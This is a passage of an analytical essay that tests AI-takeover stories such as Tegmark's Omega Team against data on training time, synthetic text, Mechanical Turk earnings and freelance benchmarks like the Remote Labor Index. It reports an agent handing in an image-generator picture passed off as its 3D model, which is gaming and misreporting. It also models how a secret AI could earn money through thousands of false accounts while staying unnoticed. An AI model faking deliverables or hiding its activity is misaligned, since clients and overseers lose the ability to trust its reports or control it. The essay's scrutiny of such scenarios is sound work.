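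Using compute this way also takes time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that models learn more from repeated text if they adjust their parameters after smaller batches of it. Smaller batches mean more adjustments, and each can start only after the previous one finishes. Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of unique text. Learning nearly everything it could from that text would take the model 214 passes and 340 million adjustments. At 2.1 seconds per adjustment, this would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s.

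Colossus 2 has enough chips to do that much arithmetic in under a month, but most of them would sit idle waiting for the next adjustment. Min estimates that spreading each adjustment over eight times as many chips would make training 3.75 times faster and that spreading it further wouldn't help, so the run would still take six years.

Min calls the example illustrative, and it extrapolates far beyond the experiments, the largest of which used 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens. A developer in a hurry could also accept a slightly worse model. In one of Min's tests, making batches eight times as large raised the model's prediction error by only about 3 percent. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, an AI that had used up its new text would need more than a weekend to learn as much as it could from the old text, however much it spent on chips.

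### Text that models write

Models can also produce training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to 36.5 trillion a year. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main K2-Horizon training set are synthetic (written by a model). The synthetic text includes worked solutions to mathematical problems, reasoning about code, and rewritten versions of existing text.

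Rewriting text is useful even though it adds no facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model often couldn't answer questions about something it had read 100 times in the same words, but could when the researchers varied the wording. *It's All Training* (2026) takes the idea much further, with a training set built entirely from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters did much better when trained on this set than on ordinary web pages. That model is tiny by current standards, though, and the models that produce synthetic text were usually trained on web text themselves.

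Synthetic text therefore helps a model learn what people already know, but is a poor source of anything new. A thousand rewritings of a film-making manual contain no information about what audiences will want next year. Villalobos and colleagues also cite studies in which the writing of models trained repeatedly on other models' output became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. DeepSeek removed mass-produced, automatically generated text from the web pages it used for V4.

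### Answers that a program can check

A model can discover things that aren't in its training text if it can test its attempts against something outside itself. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2-Horizon team trained five versions of its largest model this way, in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and then merged them into one. The versions trained in parallel, and the reinforcement learning took 4.7 days. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process, with separate experts for mathematics, coding and other fields.

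Mathematics and code suit this method because answers are easy to check. A program can compare an answer with the known solution, verify a formal proof or run software against a set of tests, often within seconds. The checks can be too narrow, as with the code that maintainers would have rejected even though it passed its tests. But they let the model practise on far more problems than people could mark.

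Self-play can provide practice without human examples. AlphaZero, a program for chess and other board games, learned by playing against itself, and the rules of each game determined who had won. Its opponent improved as fast as it did, so it never ran out of useful games. An AI could also play both film-maker and audience, or both salesman and customer, but no rules determine whether a joke is funny. The AI would learn to please an imagined audience, which might differ from a real one.

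Companies can also pay people to produce the missing data, but text in bulk would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. It is more useful to pay experts to demonstrate a difficult job or judge an AI's attempts at it, which is roughly what OpenBrain does in AI 2027. But experts are much slower than automated tests. A thousand experts who each judged 50 attempts a day would produce 50,000 judgements a day, and a thousand computers running ten-second tests could produce as many in under nine minutes.

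### When the answer takes a day

Suppose a skill takes 1,000 rounds of feedback to learn, and each attempt builds on the result of the one before. The table shows how long learning the skill would take if the AI needed no time to think. The number of rounds and the waiting times are only examples.

| Source of feedback | Wait for each round | 1,000 rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A program tests some code | 10 seconds | Under 3 hours |
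| A viewer watches a 45-minute episode | 45 minutes | 31 days |
| A client replies the next day | 1 day | Nearly 3 years |
| A shop counts a week's sales | 1 week | 19 years |

An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person doesn't finish any of these rounds sooner, because it spends the time waiting for someone or something else.

An AI can save time by running trials in parallel if no trial depends on the result of another and enough people are available to respond. For example, it could show 1,000 trailers to 1,000 groups of viewers on the same day and have all the results by evening. It can't do this if it needs to see how viewers liked the first series before deciding what to change in the second. With 100 trials a day, it would finish 1,000 trials in ten days, but it would have only ten chances to change its approach based on the results. Some business decisions can't be tested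 in parallel at all. A company has only one reputation, and once it raises its prices, customers and competitors react, so it can't try a different price under the same conditions.

The Omegas can get feedback on many tasks at once, but they have time for few rounds of it. Each round can cover thousands of microtasks, but customers take about eight hours to pay, so only about six rounds fit between Friday night and Sunday night. Prometheus finishes its first film before any audience has seen its work. By the third month, the streaming site is selling over 200 million episodes a day, and the Omegas can test almost anything on its viewers.

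Tegmark's solution is to have Prometheus learn from past reviews. Once it can predict how people will react to a film, it can use those predictions instead of waiting for a test audience. This is a sensible plan, and DeepSeek uses a related method when it trains models to score other models' work. But the reviews are all of films that people made, so the predictions become less reliable the more Prometheus's film differs from those. If Prometheus also searches thousands of scripts for the highest predicted score, it will tend to choose one that the predictor overrates, much as AI judges already tend to overrate AI work. It can discover that mistake only by showing the film to real viewers.

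A system as able as Prometheus could conceivably make one good film by Sunday night, because a century of films and reviews already contains much of what it needs. Learning from public records would work less well for running a company, because few important business decisions leave a public record of what happened and why.

### Could it learn from far less?

People learn from much less data than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years, or some 270 million tokens. V4-Pro's training set is more than 100,000 times as large. Yet people can learn to direct films and run companies, which shows that learning this efficiently is possible. If an AI used data as efficiently as people do, there would be no shortage of good text, and Prometheus's few million books would be more than it needed.

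Looking for it also takes little computing power. A typical model in the experiments by Kim and colleagues has 300 million parameters and makes 16 passes over 200 million tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 can do that in four hours, so Colossus 2 could run about a million such tests at once, though the results might not carry over to large models.

One reply is that counting only words makes people look like more efficient learners than they are. A child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and learns from sights, sounds and the results of its own actions as well as from language. Nobody knows how much of this an AI would have to replace.

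The measured gains are also far smaller than the gap. Kim and colleagues cut the data needed by a factor of 5 in general training and 17.5 on mathematical text, but the gap is a factor of 100,000. Training efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and Villalobos and colleagues attribute part of that gain to better use of data. Even if better use of data accounted for all of it, closing the gap would take more than twelve years. A software feedback loop or a discovery of the kind Byrnes expects could shorten that, but neither is a reason to assume the gap will close over a weekend.

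Human learners also have to wait for feedback. A young director may learn more from one failed film than a language model would from a thousand, but she still has to make the film and see how audiences respond. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably have to learn from the real world too, through conversations or experiments, to know more about the world than people do. If better learning reduced the 1,000 rounds to 50, an AI that completed one round a day would need seven weeks instead of nearly three years. That would be fast enough for AI 2027 or Clymer's story but not for the Omegas' weekend. With one round a week, it would need almost a year.

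## Could it earn its first money from small online tasks?

The Omega Team needs money before it has an audience, and it earns its first income on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Microtasks suit an AI that needs money quickly because each takes a few minutes, thousands are available at once, and customers don't expect to know who does them. They could fund the rest of the plan only if customers spent enough on the site, and Amazon didn't publish most of the figures needed to check this.

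### How the site worked

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (Hitlin, 2016) describes how the site worked. A customer, called a requester, posted a small task that was easy for people and hard for computers, with instructions and a reward. Workers took tasks first come, first served and submitted their answers through the site. The requester then approved the work and paid for it, or rejected it and paid nothing. Amazon charged the requester a commission on top of the reward.

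Hitlin's team at the Pew Research Center recorded 2,123 groups of tasks over five days in December 2015. In 37 percent of the groups, workers copied information from pictures, often of shop receipts. Transcription made up another 26 percent, and surveys and classification made up 13 percent each. Five businesses posted more than half of the groups, and 61 percent of groups paid ten cents or less per task. Large groups tended to pay the least, so the typical task paid less than the typical group. Ipeirotis, in *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace*, counted individual tasks in 2009 and 2010 and found that 70 percent paid five cents or less.

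By Friday night, Prometheus can do about half of the task categories. That no longer sounds ambitious, since current models can read receipts and transcribe speech. Access to the tasks was a separate problem, because a requester could accept only workers with an approval rate above 95 percent, or only workers living in the United States, as 19 percent of Hitlin's groups did. The team's false accounts would need a record of good work before the launch, but the team has months to build one.

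### The story's own sums

The implied stake of $21,000 on Friday night is based on four doublings, ending early on Sunday. If the doubling continues until Sunday night, there is time for six, and a stake of about $5,200 is enough.

If the team earns $2 for each $1 it spends on computing, a profit of $1 million a day requires $2 million a day from requesters, half of which goes on computing. The $1 million could also be the whole payment, before costs. The test here uses that reading because it makes the story more plausible.

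The timing is a smaller problem. The eight hours have to include the wait for the requester's approval, and requesters approved work when it suited them. Ipeirotis also found that they posted much less work at weekends than on weekdays, with a peak on Tuesdays, so the Omegas earn their money on the two days with the least new work. If each payment took a working day to arrive, six doublings would take more than a week. The team could accept that delay or use its own money until the payments arrived.

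### How much did requesters spend?

One way to estimate the size of the market is to multiply the number of people working at any moment by their hourly pay. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Hara, Adams and colleagues, calculates pay from logs of 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017, recorded by a browser plugin that 2,676 workers had chosen to install. The average worker earned $3.13 an hour and the median worker $1.77, and only 4 percent earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. American workers reported somewhat higher pay in Hitlin's survey, with 52 percent earning less than $5 an hour and 8 percent earning $8 or more. Neither group was a random sample.

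*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) puts the number of workers available at any given time at about 2,450. Multiplying that by the average hourly wage and by 24 hours gives $184,000 a day. Rounding to 2,000 workers and $3 an hour gives $144,000, about a seventh of the Omegas' income. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions.

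| Assumption | People working at once | Pay per hour | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median worker's pay | 2,450 | $1.77 | $104,000 |
| Average worker's pay | 2,450 | $3.13 | $184,000 |
| Average pay, more workers (from web traffic) | 4,400 | $3.13 | $330,000 |
| Rate paid by the average requester | 2,450 | $11.58 | $681,000 |
| What the story needs | 13,300 | $3.13 | $1 million |

The pay rate in the fourth row is far too high. Hara and colleagues found that the average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but requesters who paid less posted much more of the work. Even at $11.58 an hour, the total is less than the figure in the story.

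The number of workers is less certain than the pay. Difallah and colleagues estimated it with a method ecologists use to count animals. They posted a short survey every 15 minutes for 28 months, and each worker could answer once in 30 days. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered. In June, 2,828 did, including 593 who had also answered in April. If every worker were equally likely to answer, the April group's share of the June answers would equal its share of all workers, and the site would have 2,812 × 2,828 / 593, or about 13,400, workers. But a few people answered often and most rarely did, which makes this estimate far too low. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that 178,800 people had been available at some time during the 28 months.

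The researchers then multiplied 178,800 by the average chance that a worker turned up in a month's sample, about 1.4 percent, and got 2,450, which they interpret as the number of workers available at any given time. But a survey every 15 minutes can collect only 2,880 answers in 30 days, so the calculation roughly reproduces the number of surveys they posted. If they had posted twice as many, the result would probably have been about twice as high, so 2,450 is a weak guide to how many people were working at once.

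Web traffic gives a rough check. Hitlin cites figures from Alexa, a tracking company then owned by Amazon, which counted 750,000 visitors in December 2015. Each visited almost eight times and spent about 33 minutes a day on the site. If the 33 minutes is an average over only the days they visited, about 4,400 people were on the site at once on average, including requesters and people who were just looking.

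At $3.13 an hour, $1 million a day pays for about 320,000 hours of work, or 22 hours a week for each of 100,000 workers. Only 24 percent of the workers in Hitlin's survey said they worked 21 hours or more a week, even though most of them used the site every day. A pool of 100,000 is a reasonable size for this test. In *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?*, Moss and Litman counted 80,000 to 85,000 active American workers a year on TurkPrime, a service researchers used to post tasks, and they regard those numbers as a minimum.

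Ipeirotis measured spending more directly, though much earlier. His program read the list of available tasks every hour from January 2009 to April 2010. On the median day, workers completed tasks worth $1,155. The program missed tasks that appeared and disappeared between readings, and it counted a task once even if the requester wanted ten people to do it, so he considered his totals accurate only to within a factor of ten. Ten times his figure is still less than $12,000 a day. In all, he recorded 6.7 million tasks worth $529,259, an amount the Omegas would earn in 13 hours.

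The wage-based estimate for 2015 to 2017 is about 160 times Ipeirotis's daily figure. Growth and the missing repeats must explain some of the gap, but nobody can say how much without later counts of the same kind. By both estimates, the story's income is too high. Around the time Tegmark was writing, it was probably at least three times what all the workers on the site earned, and possibly far more. Prometheus can do only half of the categories, so the real shortfall is about twice as large.

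Staying unnoticed would also be harder than the story suggests. A person working eight hours at the average rate earned $25 a day. To earn $1 million a day without any account standing out, the team would need 40,000 accounts instead of the thousands it has. The best-paid tasks were often poor targets for an AI. The average task on CloudResearch, a service for academic researchers, paid about a dollar in 2016 and 2017, but the researchers were paying to learn how people think and behave.

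A million dollars a day seems less absurd compared with the whole market for online work. Hitlin cites a World Bank estimate that the industry took in about $2 billion in 2013, or $5.5 million a day, with a forecast of $15 billion to $25 billion a year by 2020. But the industry includes commissioned projects that are much larger than microtasks, harder to complete, and harder to do under a false name. An AI limited to microtasks would have had to work on many sites at once and would still probably have earned less than Tegmark assumes.

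### Why the price would fall

The income would also shrink once other people had similar AI. Requesters paid a person five cents to read a receipt because a computer couldn't do it. Once a model can do it for less, requesters can run the model themselves and have no reason to pay a stranger to do so.

Suppose a task, such as reading a receipt, takes 1,000 tokens. A copy of a model with ten trillion parameters, running on rented H100s at the prices and speeds used earlier for Sable's chips, costs about $90 a day and produces 3.9 million tokens. It could do 3,900 tasks a day at 2.3 cents each. If each task pays five cents, the owner gets back a little over $2 for each $1 spent on computing, which matches Tegmark's figure. But reading receipts doesn't require such a large model. A model with a tenth of the parameters could do it for about a quarter of a cent per task. Once several companies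 sell models like that, competition pushes the price towards a quarter of a cent, and the owner of the larger model, which still costs 2.3 cents per task, loses money on every receipt.

Lower prices could also increase demand. A shop that paid people to read a thousand receipts might have a model read a million. An AI company can make a lot of money from that demand by selling its model openly to as many customers as it can, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. The Omegas can't do that without revealing what they have built.

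By 2023, some workers on Mechanical Turk were doing what the Omegas do, on a small scale. Researchers in Switzerland estimated that year that 33 to 46 percent of the workers on a task they posted had used a language model to do it. News reports, including Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*, usually give only the higher figure. The estimate covers a single task, so it doesn't measure how common the practice was across the site. Still, those workers were being paid for human work that a model had done, and their customers could have bought the same work directly from the model's owner.

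From 2018, Amazon promoted Mechanical Turk as a source of labelled data for training AI. But according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, AI laboratories now tend to use specialized vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts for difficult cases and judgements of quality. So demand moved towards work that models couldn't yet do well.

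### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Amazon Mechanical Turk on 30 July 2026 and told existing users that the change would not affect them. On 25 August, it announced that it would close the whole site on 30 September (PYMNTS, *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk*, 2026).

Amazon's notice said only that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided on the closure "following an assessment". TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) notes that the company gave no specific reason. Others have suggested some. Krista Pawloski, an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, said the site had been in decline for years and that Amazon seemed to invest less in it as newer competitors appeared and workers left for them. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* puts more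 weight on AI tools that increasingly do the same work better than people. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing*, Kauffman (2026), who once relied on the site for a full-time income, sees a large company abandoning a business built on underpaid workers once it no longer served the company's purposes.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside Amazon can say how much each one mattered. The closure fits the argument that automation lowers the price of a task but doesn't prove it, because a neglected site can lose customers to better-run rivals even without AI. Some demand for the work remained until the end. TechRadar reports that some insurance and travel firms still relied on the site's workers in August and were rushing to find replacements.

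### What is a secret lead worth?

The argument about falling prices has a weakness when applied to the Omegas, because nobody else has Prometheus. Requesters can't buy it, so in 2017 they would go on paying human prices for as long as the team kept its secret.

The price could still fall, though more slowly. Requesters set the rewards, and they generally get faster results by offering more. A requester whose tasks came back within minutes could try offering less. In *The Dynamics of Micro-Task Crowdsourcing*, Difallah, Catasta and colleagues (2015) studied five years of the site's records and reported that supply and demand affected task prices. An AI doing a large part of the work would greatly increase supply.

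Work on the whole site is worth $184,000 a day. If Prometheus takes all the work in half of the categories, it receives $92,000 a day. At the story's rate of return, half of that pays for computing and the other $46,000 is profit. If the daily profit then halves every H days, the secret is worth $46,000 × H / ln 2 in total, or about $66,000 times H.

| Time for the daily profit to halve | Profit in the first month | Profit in total |
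|---|---|---|
| One week | $440,000 | $460,000 |
| One month | $1 million | $2 million |
| Six months | $1.3 million | $12 million |
| One year | $1.3 million | $24 million |

The slower rates look more realistic. Capable language models were on sale from 2023, yet requesters were still hiring people on the site three years later. Businesses take time to learn that a machine can do a job, connect the machine to their systems and trust the results, and they would have even less reason to change if the system were secret.

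A window like this would bring in useful money, but not enough to pay for the next stage on Tegmark's schedule. At a profit of $46,000 a day, the AI would need about three weeks to pay for the first film, instead of one day. The nine episodes for the streaming site's opening would take more than six months if they cost $1 million each, even if prices never fell. The same daily profit would rent enough H100s to run about 500 copies of the large model, a useful workforce for a small group. But even $24 million is only about 3 percent of the price of a training run like Grok 4's.

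An AI trying this now would be in a weaker position than Prometheus in 2017. To earn more than its running costs, it would have to sell work that public models can't yet do. Those models can already read receipts, so even a large secret lead over other systems wouldn't make that task profitable. The harder work usually comes as whole projects that have to satisfy a client at the end.

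## Can AI agents complete paid freelance projects?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data vendor Scale AI released it in October 2025. It contains 240 projects, most of which a client had paid a freelancer to complete. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, works without help and hands in its result. People decide whether a client would have accepted the result.

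### How the test works

To build the collection of projects in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and removed those that didn't suit a standard test. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought 550 of their old projects, for an average of $41 each. After checking these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, product design, architecture, audio production and data analysis.

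The reported prices add up to $143,991, an average of $600 per project across all 240, or $632.60 across the 95 percent with a known price. The median is lower, at $200, because a few large projects, including one priced at $22,500, raise the average. Freelancers took an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours.

Three people compare the agent's files with the freelancer's, usually for about 11 minutes, and the majority decides whether the agent's work is worse, as good, or better. They try to judge as a reasonable client would, and they forgive small flaws in the agent's work if the freelancer's has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's. The judges agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves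 and its faults become harder to spot.

The choice of projects affects the automation rate in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to clients or working in a team, which would probably be harder for an agent. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, and back-end programming, because judges can't easily inspect it in a web browser. So the rate doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do. *Remote Labor Index*, a page in Epoch AI's benchmark reviews, gives the verdict "Not enough info", and outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects.

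### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

At the launch, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 4.2 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July, reports later scores of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5.

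Some accounts give 16.1 percent for Fable 5, including *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the test was complete. The difference between 16.1 percent and 15.8 percent (38 successes in 240 projects) is much smaller than the uncertainty from having so few projects. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 successes in 240 would be compatible with a true rate of 12 to 21 percent.

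Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, money and tools. The first agents had about an hour for each project and a budget of at most $30. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as 3D modelling and video editing, and a powerful chip when a project needed one. Their budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. They also worked in a worker-critic loop, in which one agent did the project and another checked it as a demanding client would. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the instructions. The worker then revised the files until the critic approved them or the money ran out.

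The Center for AI Safety found that the loop improves results but does not say by how much. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard includes no older model rerun under the July conditions, which would be the simplest way to separate the effect of the model from that of the method. Still, the models probably account for much of the rise. In their Epoch AI report *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tried Claude Opus 4.5, which completed only 3.75 percent of projects. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 shared the July setup, yet Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its larger budget may have helped, but its higher prices offset at least some of the difference.

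An AI looking for income could set up its own critic and install the same software, so the whole rise counts in favor of takeover stories. Newer agents would probably do better still, because the July leaderboard doesn't include models released since. The Center for AI Safety considers operating graphical software the agents' weakest skill, and newer models are better at it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

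### What agents get right and wrong

In 2025, agents succeeded mostly at projects where they could create something new from a short description. Manus made two Halloween adverts for Facebook from a client's recipe pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 built an interactive map of happiness scores around the world. Agents also made sound effects for a retro video game and separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment.

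The agents did badly when they had to edit existing work or keep several files consistent. In one project that Scale AI describes, the client wanted a different cut of diamond in a ring. The agent ignored the client's picture and handed in two newly generated images, which showed two different rings. Other agents delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or drew a house that changed from one view to the next. In about 400 assessments, the judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent.

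Fable 5 did much better on a similar ring project, but the prongs holding the stone still looked carelessly made. The Center for AI Safety says a client would have rejected the ring, along with Fable 5's advert for a tree-care company and its apartment plans. For the same apartment, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The actual model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

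Fakes like this are hard to catch automatically. Because human judges are slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center tuned it to match human verdicts on four earlier models, which had completed 3.3 percent of projects between them. The AI judge then put GPT-5.5's completion rate at 17.9 percent, nearly three times the human judges' figure, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8 percent, more than twice theirs. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track relative progress. But to spot the fake bathroom, a judge must open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes, and AI judges are bad at this for the same reason AI workers are.

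An agent that sells its work has the same problem when it checks its own files. If Opus 4.8 delivered only the projects that the AI judge approved, clients would reject 56 percent of them, even if they included every project a client would accept. For GPT-5.5, clients would reject 65 percent.

### Why longer projects are not harder

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4 percent of the projects in the collection, far fewer than its METR time horizon of 12 hours would imply. On METR's curve, it should complete about half of the projects that take a freelancer 11.5 hours, the median here.

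When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, whereas a horizon curve requires them to fall. In METR's tasks, most of which involve software, a longer task probably just has more steps that can go wrong. Freelance work is more varied, and a model's success depends more on the skills a project needs than on its length. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models can't do it reliably. The models can take minutes to finish some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours.

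Longer projects pay more, so if they are no harder for an AI than short ones, an AI that needs money can compete for expensive work as well as cheap work.

### What one project earns

An agent that takes every project and succeeds on an average mix of them earns $600 times its automation rate on each attempt.

| Model | Automation rate | Income per attempt | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
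| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

If every attempt reached its cost cap, Opus 4.8 would break even and Fable 5 would lose $55 a project. Fable 5 succeeds almost twice as often, but its cap is three times as high.

However, the Center for AI Safety set these caps high enough that most attempts would cost less. In 2025, with a cap of $30, the average attempt cost $2.34. Fable 5 would make a profit if its attempts cost less than $95 on average. An AI running its own weights wouldn't pay a developer's prices. At the rental prices used earlier for Sable's chips, running one copy of a ten-trillion-parameter model costs about $90 for 24 hours, so the AI would roughly break even if each attempt took that long and make a profit if it worked faster.

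An agent that fails at almost every project can still be profitable if each attempt costs little. Manus succeeded in only six of its 240 attempts, but those six were worth $1,720, or about $7 per attempt. The average agent spent a third of that on an attempt, so even Manus would have made a profit on paper.

Those six successes also show that $600 may be too high, because they paid only $287 each on average. If Fable 5's successes pay as little, it earns $45 an attempt instead of $95. The finding about longer projects suggests that the newer models are not limited to low-paid work. Even so, one $22,500 project makes up nearly a sixth of the collection's total value. Without it, the average falls to about $510 and Fable 5's income to about $80 an attempt.

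The test also leaves out the work and expense of getting hired. A freelancer has to write proposals, answer questions and pay the platform's commission, and many proposals don't win a job. A failed attempt in the test costs only the computing, but a real client who gets bad work can refuse to pay and leave a bad review. At Fable 5's automation rate, about five clients in six would receive work they couldn't accept, and a freelancer with those reviews would soon have no clients.

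### Choosing the right jobs

An agent could avoid most of these failures if it knew beforehand which projects it could complete. The table shows how much Fable 5 would gain from choosing its projects, assuming every attempt costs $150 and every success pays $600.

| Projects the agent accepts | Attempts that succeed | Income per attempt | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 16% | $95 | −$55 |
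| 80% of those it can do, 50% of the rest | 23% | $139 | −$11 |
| 80% of those it can do, 20% of the rest | 43% | $258 | $108 |
| Only those it can do | 100% | $600 | $450 |

At these prices, the agent breaks even when one attempt in four succeeds, so crude screening is enough to cover its costs. It could easily screen by type of work, taking adverts, logos, sound editing and data charts and avoiding architecture. After a few hundred projects, it could also learn from its own records. It would still struggle to predict which of two similar projects it would complete successfully, since the AI judge did badly even when it could look at the finished files.

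People could help with both choosing and checking. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarizes Upwork's own tests, in which advanced agents working alone completed only a limited share of simple tasks. They did significantly better with human help, and better still when people stepped in several times. An AI without human partners would have to pay for that help.

### Why scores differ so much between benchmarks

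Brand and Burnham compare the Remote Labor Index with two other tests of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Mercor's APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
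| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Method of judging | People compare AI and human work | People compare AI and human work | An AI checks a list of required facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 Pro did as well as the human expert or better on 74 percent of GDPval's tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses nearly the same measure, so the gap between the two scores comes mostly from the kind of work tested. GDPval's tasks are mainly research and writing, while most of the freelance projects need pictures, sound, video or 3D models. APEX-Agents adds another difficulty by giving the agent a folder full of irrelevant files, as a real office might. APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, so its score may understate how well AI does on ordinary work in those professions.

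Newer models have kept improving at this kind of work. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That is over 100 points higher than Fable 5's rating. On the usual scale for such ratings, the test's AI judge would prefer Opus 5's work to Fable 5's about 64 percent of the time. But the rating relies on an AI judge and compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show how often the work is as good as a person's.

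An AI that needed money would choose the work it does best, so its success rate could be closer to GDPval's than to the Remote Labor Index's. Brand and Burnham warn that this wouldn't mean it could do whole jobs. The tasks in all three benchmarks, like METR's, are self-contained. The agent gets complete instructions at the start and hands in a single answer, with none of the back-and-forth of a real job. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change work the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time assigning and checking them.

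Epoch AI has since tested this on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models tried 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and that the verdict on automating Epoch was "not yet". In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average against a list of requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors and found that none of the six models compared met Epoch's standard for an employee.

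These results are stronger evidence against an AI's ability to replace an employee than against its ability to freelance. A client who posts a project has already separated it from the rest of the business and written down most of what the freelancer needs to know. But clients pay for finished work, so an agent that meets two-thirds of the requirements may earn nothing unless someone completes the rest.

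### How much work is there?

To earn the Omegas' $1 million a day at $600 a project, an AI would have to complete about 1,670 projects every day. Sable's 2,000 GPUs would provide enough computing power for this. They could run about 1,800 copies of a large model, which would earn almost $1.1 million a day if each copy completed one project a day. Finding that many projects would be harder.

The data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025, or about 6,000 a day, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The table shows what an AI could earn if these projects paid $600 on average and it could complete the same share of them as of Remote Labor Index projects.

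| Automation rate | Projects a day it could do | Daily income if it won them all | Daily income if it won one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 950 | $570,000 | $57,000 |
| 50% | 3,000 | $1.8 million | $180,000 |
| 100% | 6,000 | $3.6 million | $360,000 |

An AI at Fable 5's level could not earn $1 million a day from Upwork alone, even if it won every project it could do. To earn that much, an AI that could do every project would have to win 28 percent of them. The true limits are probably somewhat looser, because Vollna may not have counted every project and the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of the writing and programming that AI does best. Other platforms would add more work. But some projects never lead to a hire, and human freelancers and other people's agents would bid for the rest.

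As with microtasks, the AI would need many false accounts to stay unnoticed. It would need almost 12,000 if each completed one project a week, which is already fast for work that takes a person 29 hours on average.

The wider market looks much larger. An Upwork-commissioned study estimates that flexible digital knowledge work will be worth $1.3 trillion in 2028. An income of $1 million a day would be 0.03 percent of that. But the estimate covers far more than the projects clients post on open platforms, and much of this work probably goes to people and agencies that clients already know. Upwork also has an interest in a large figure.

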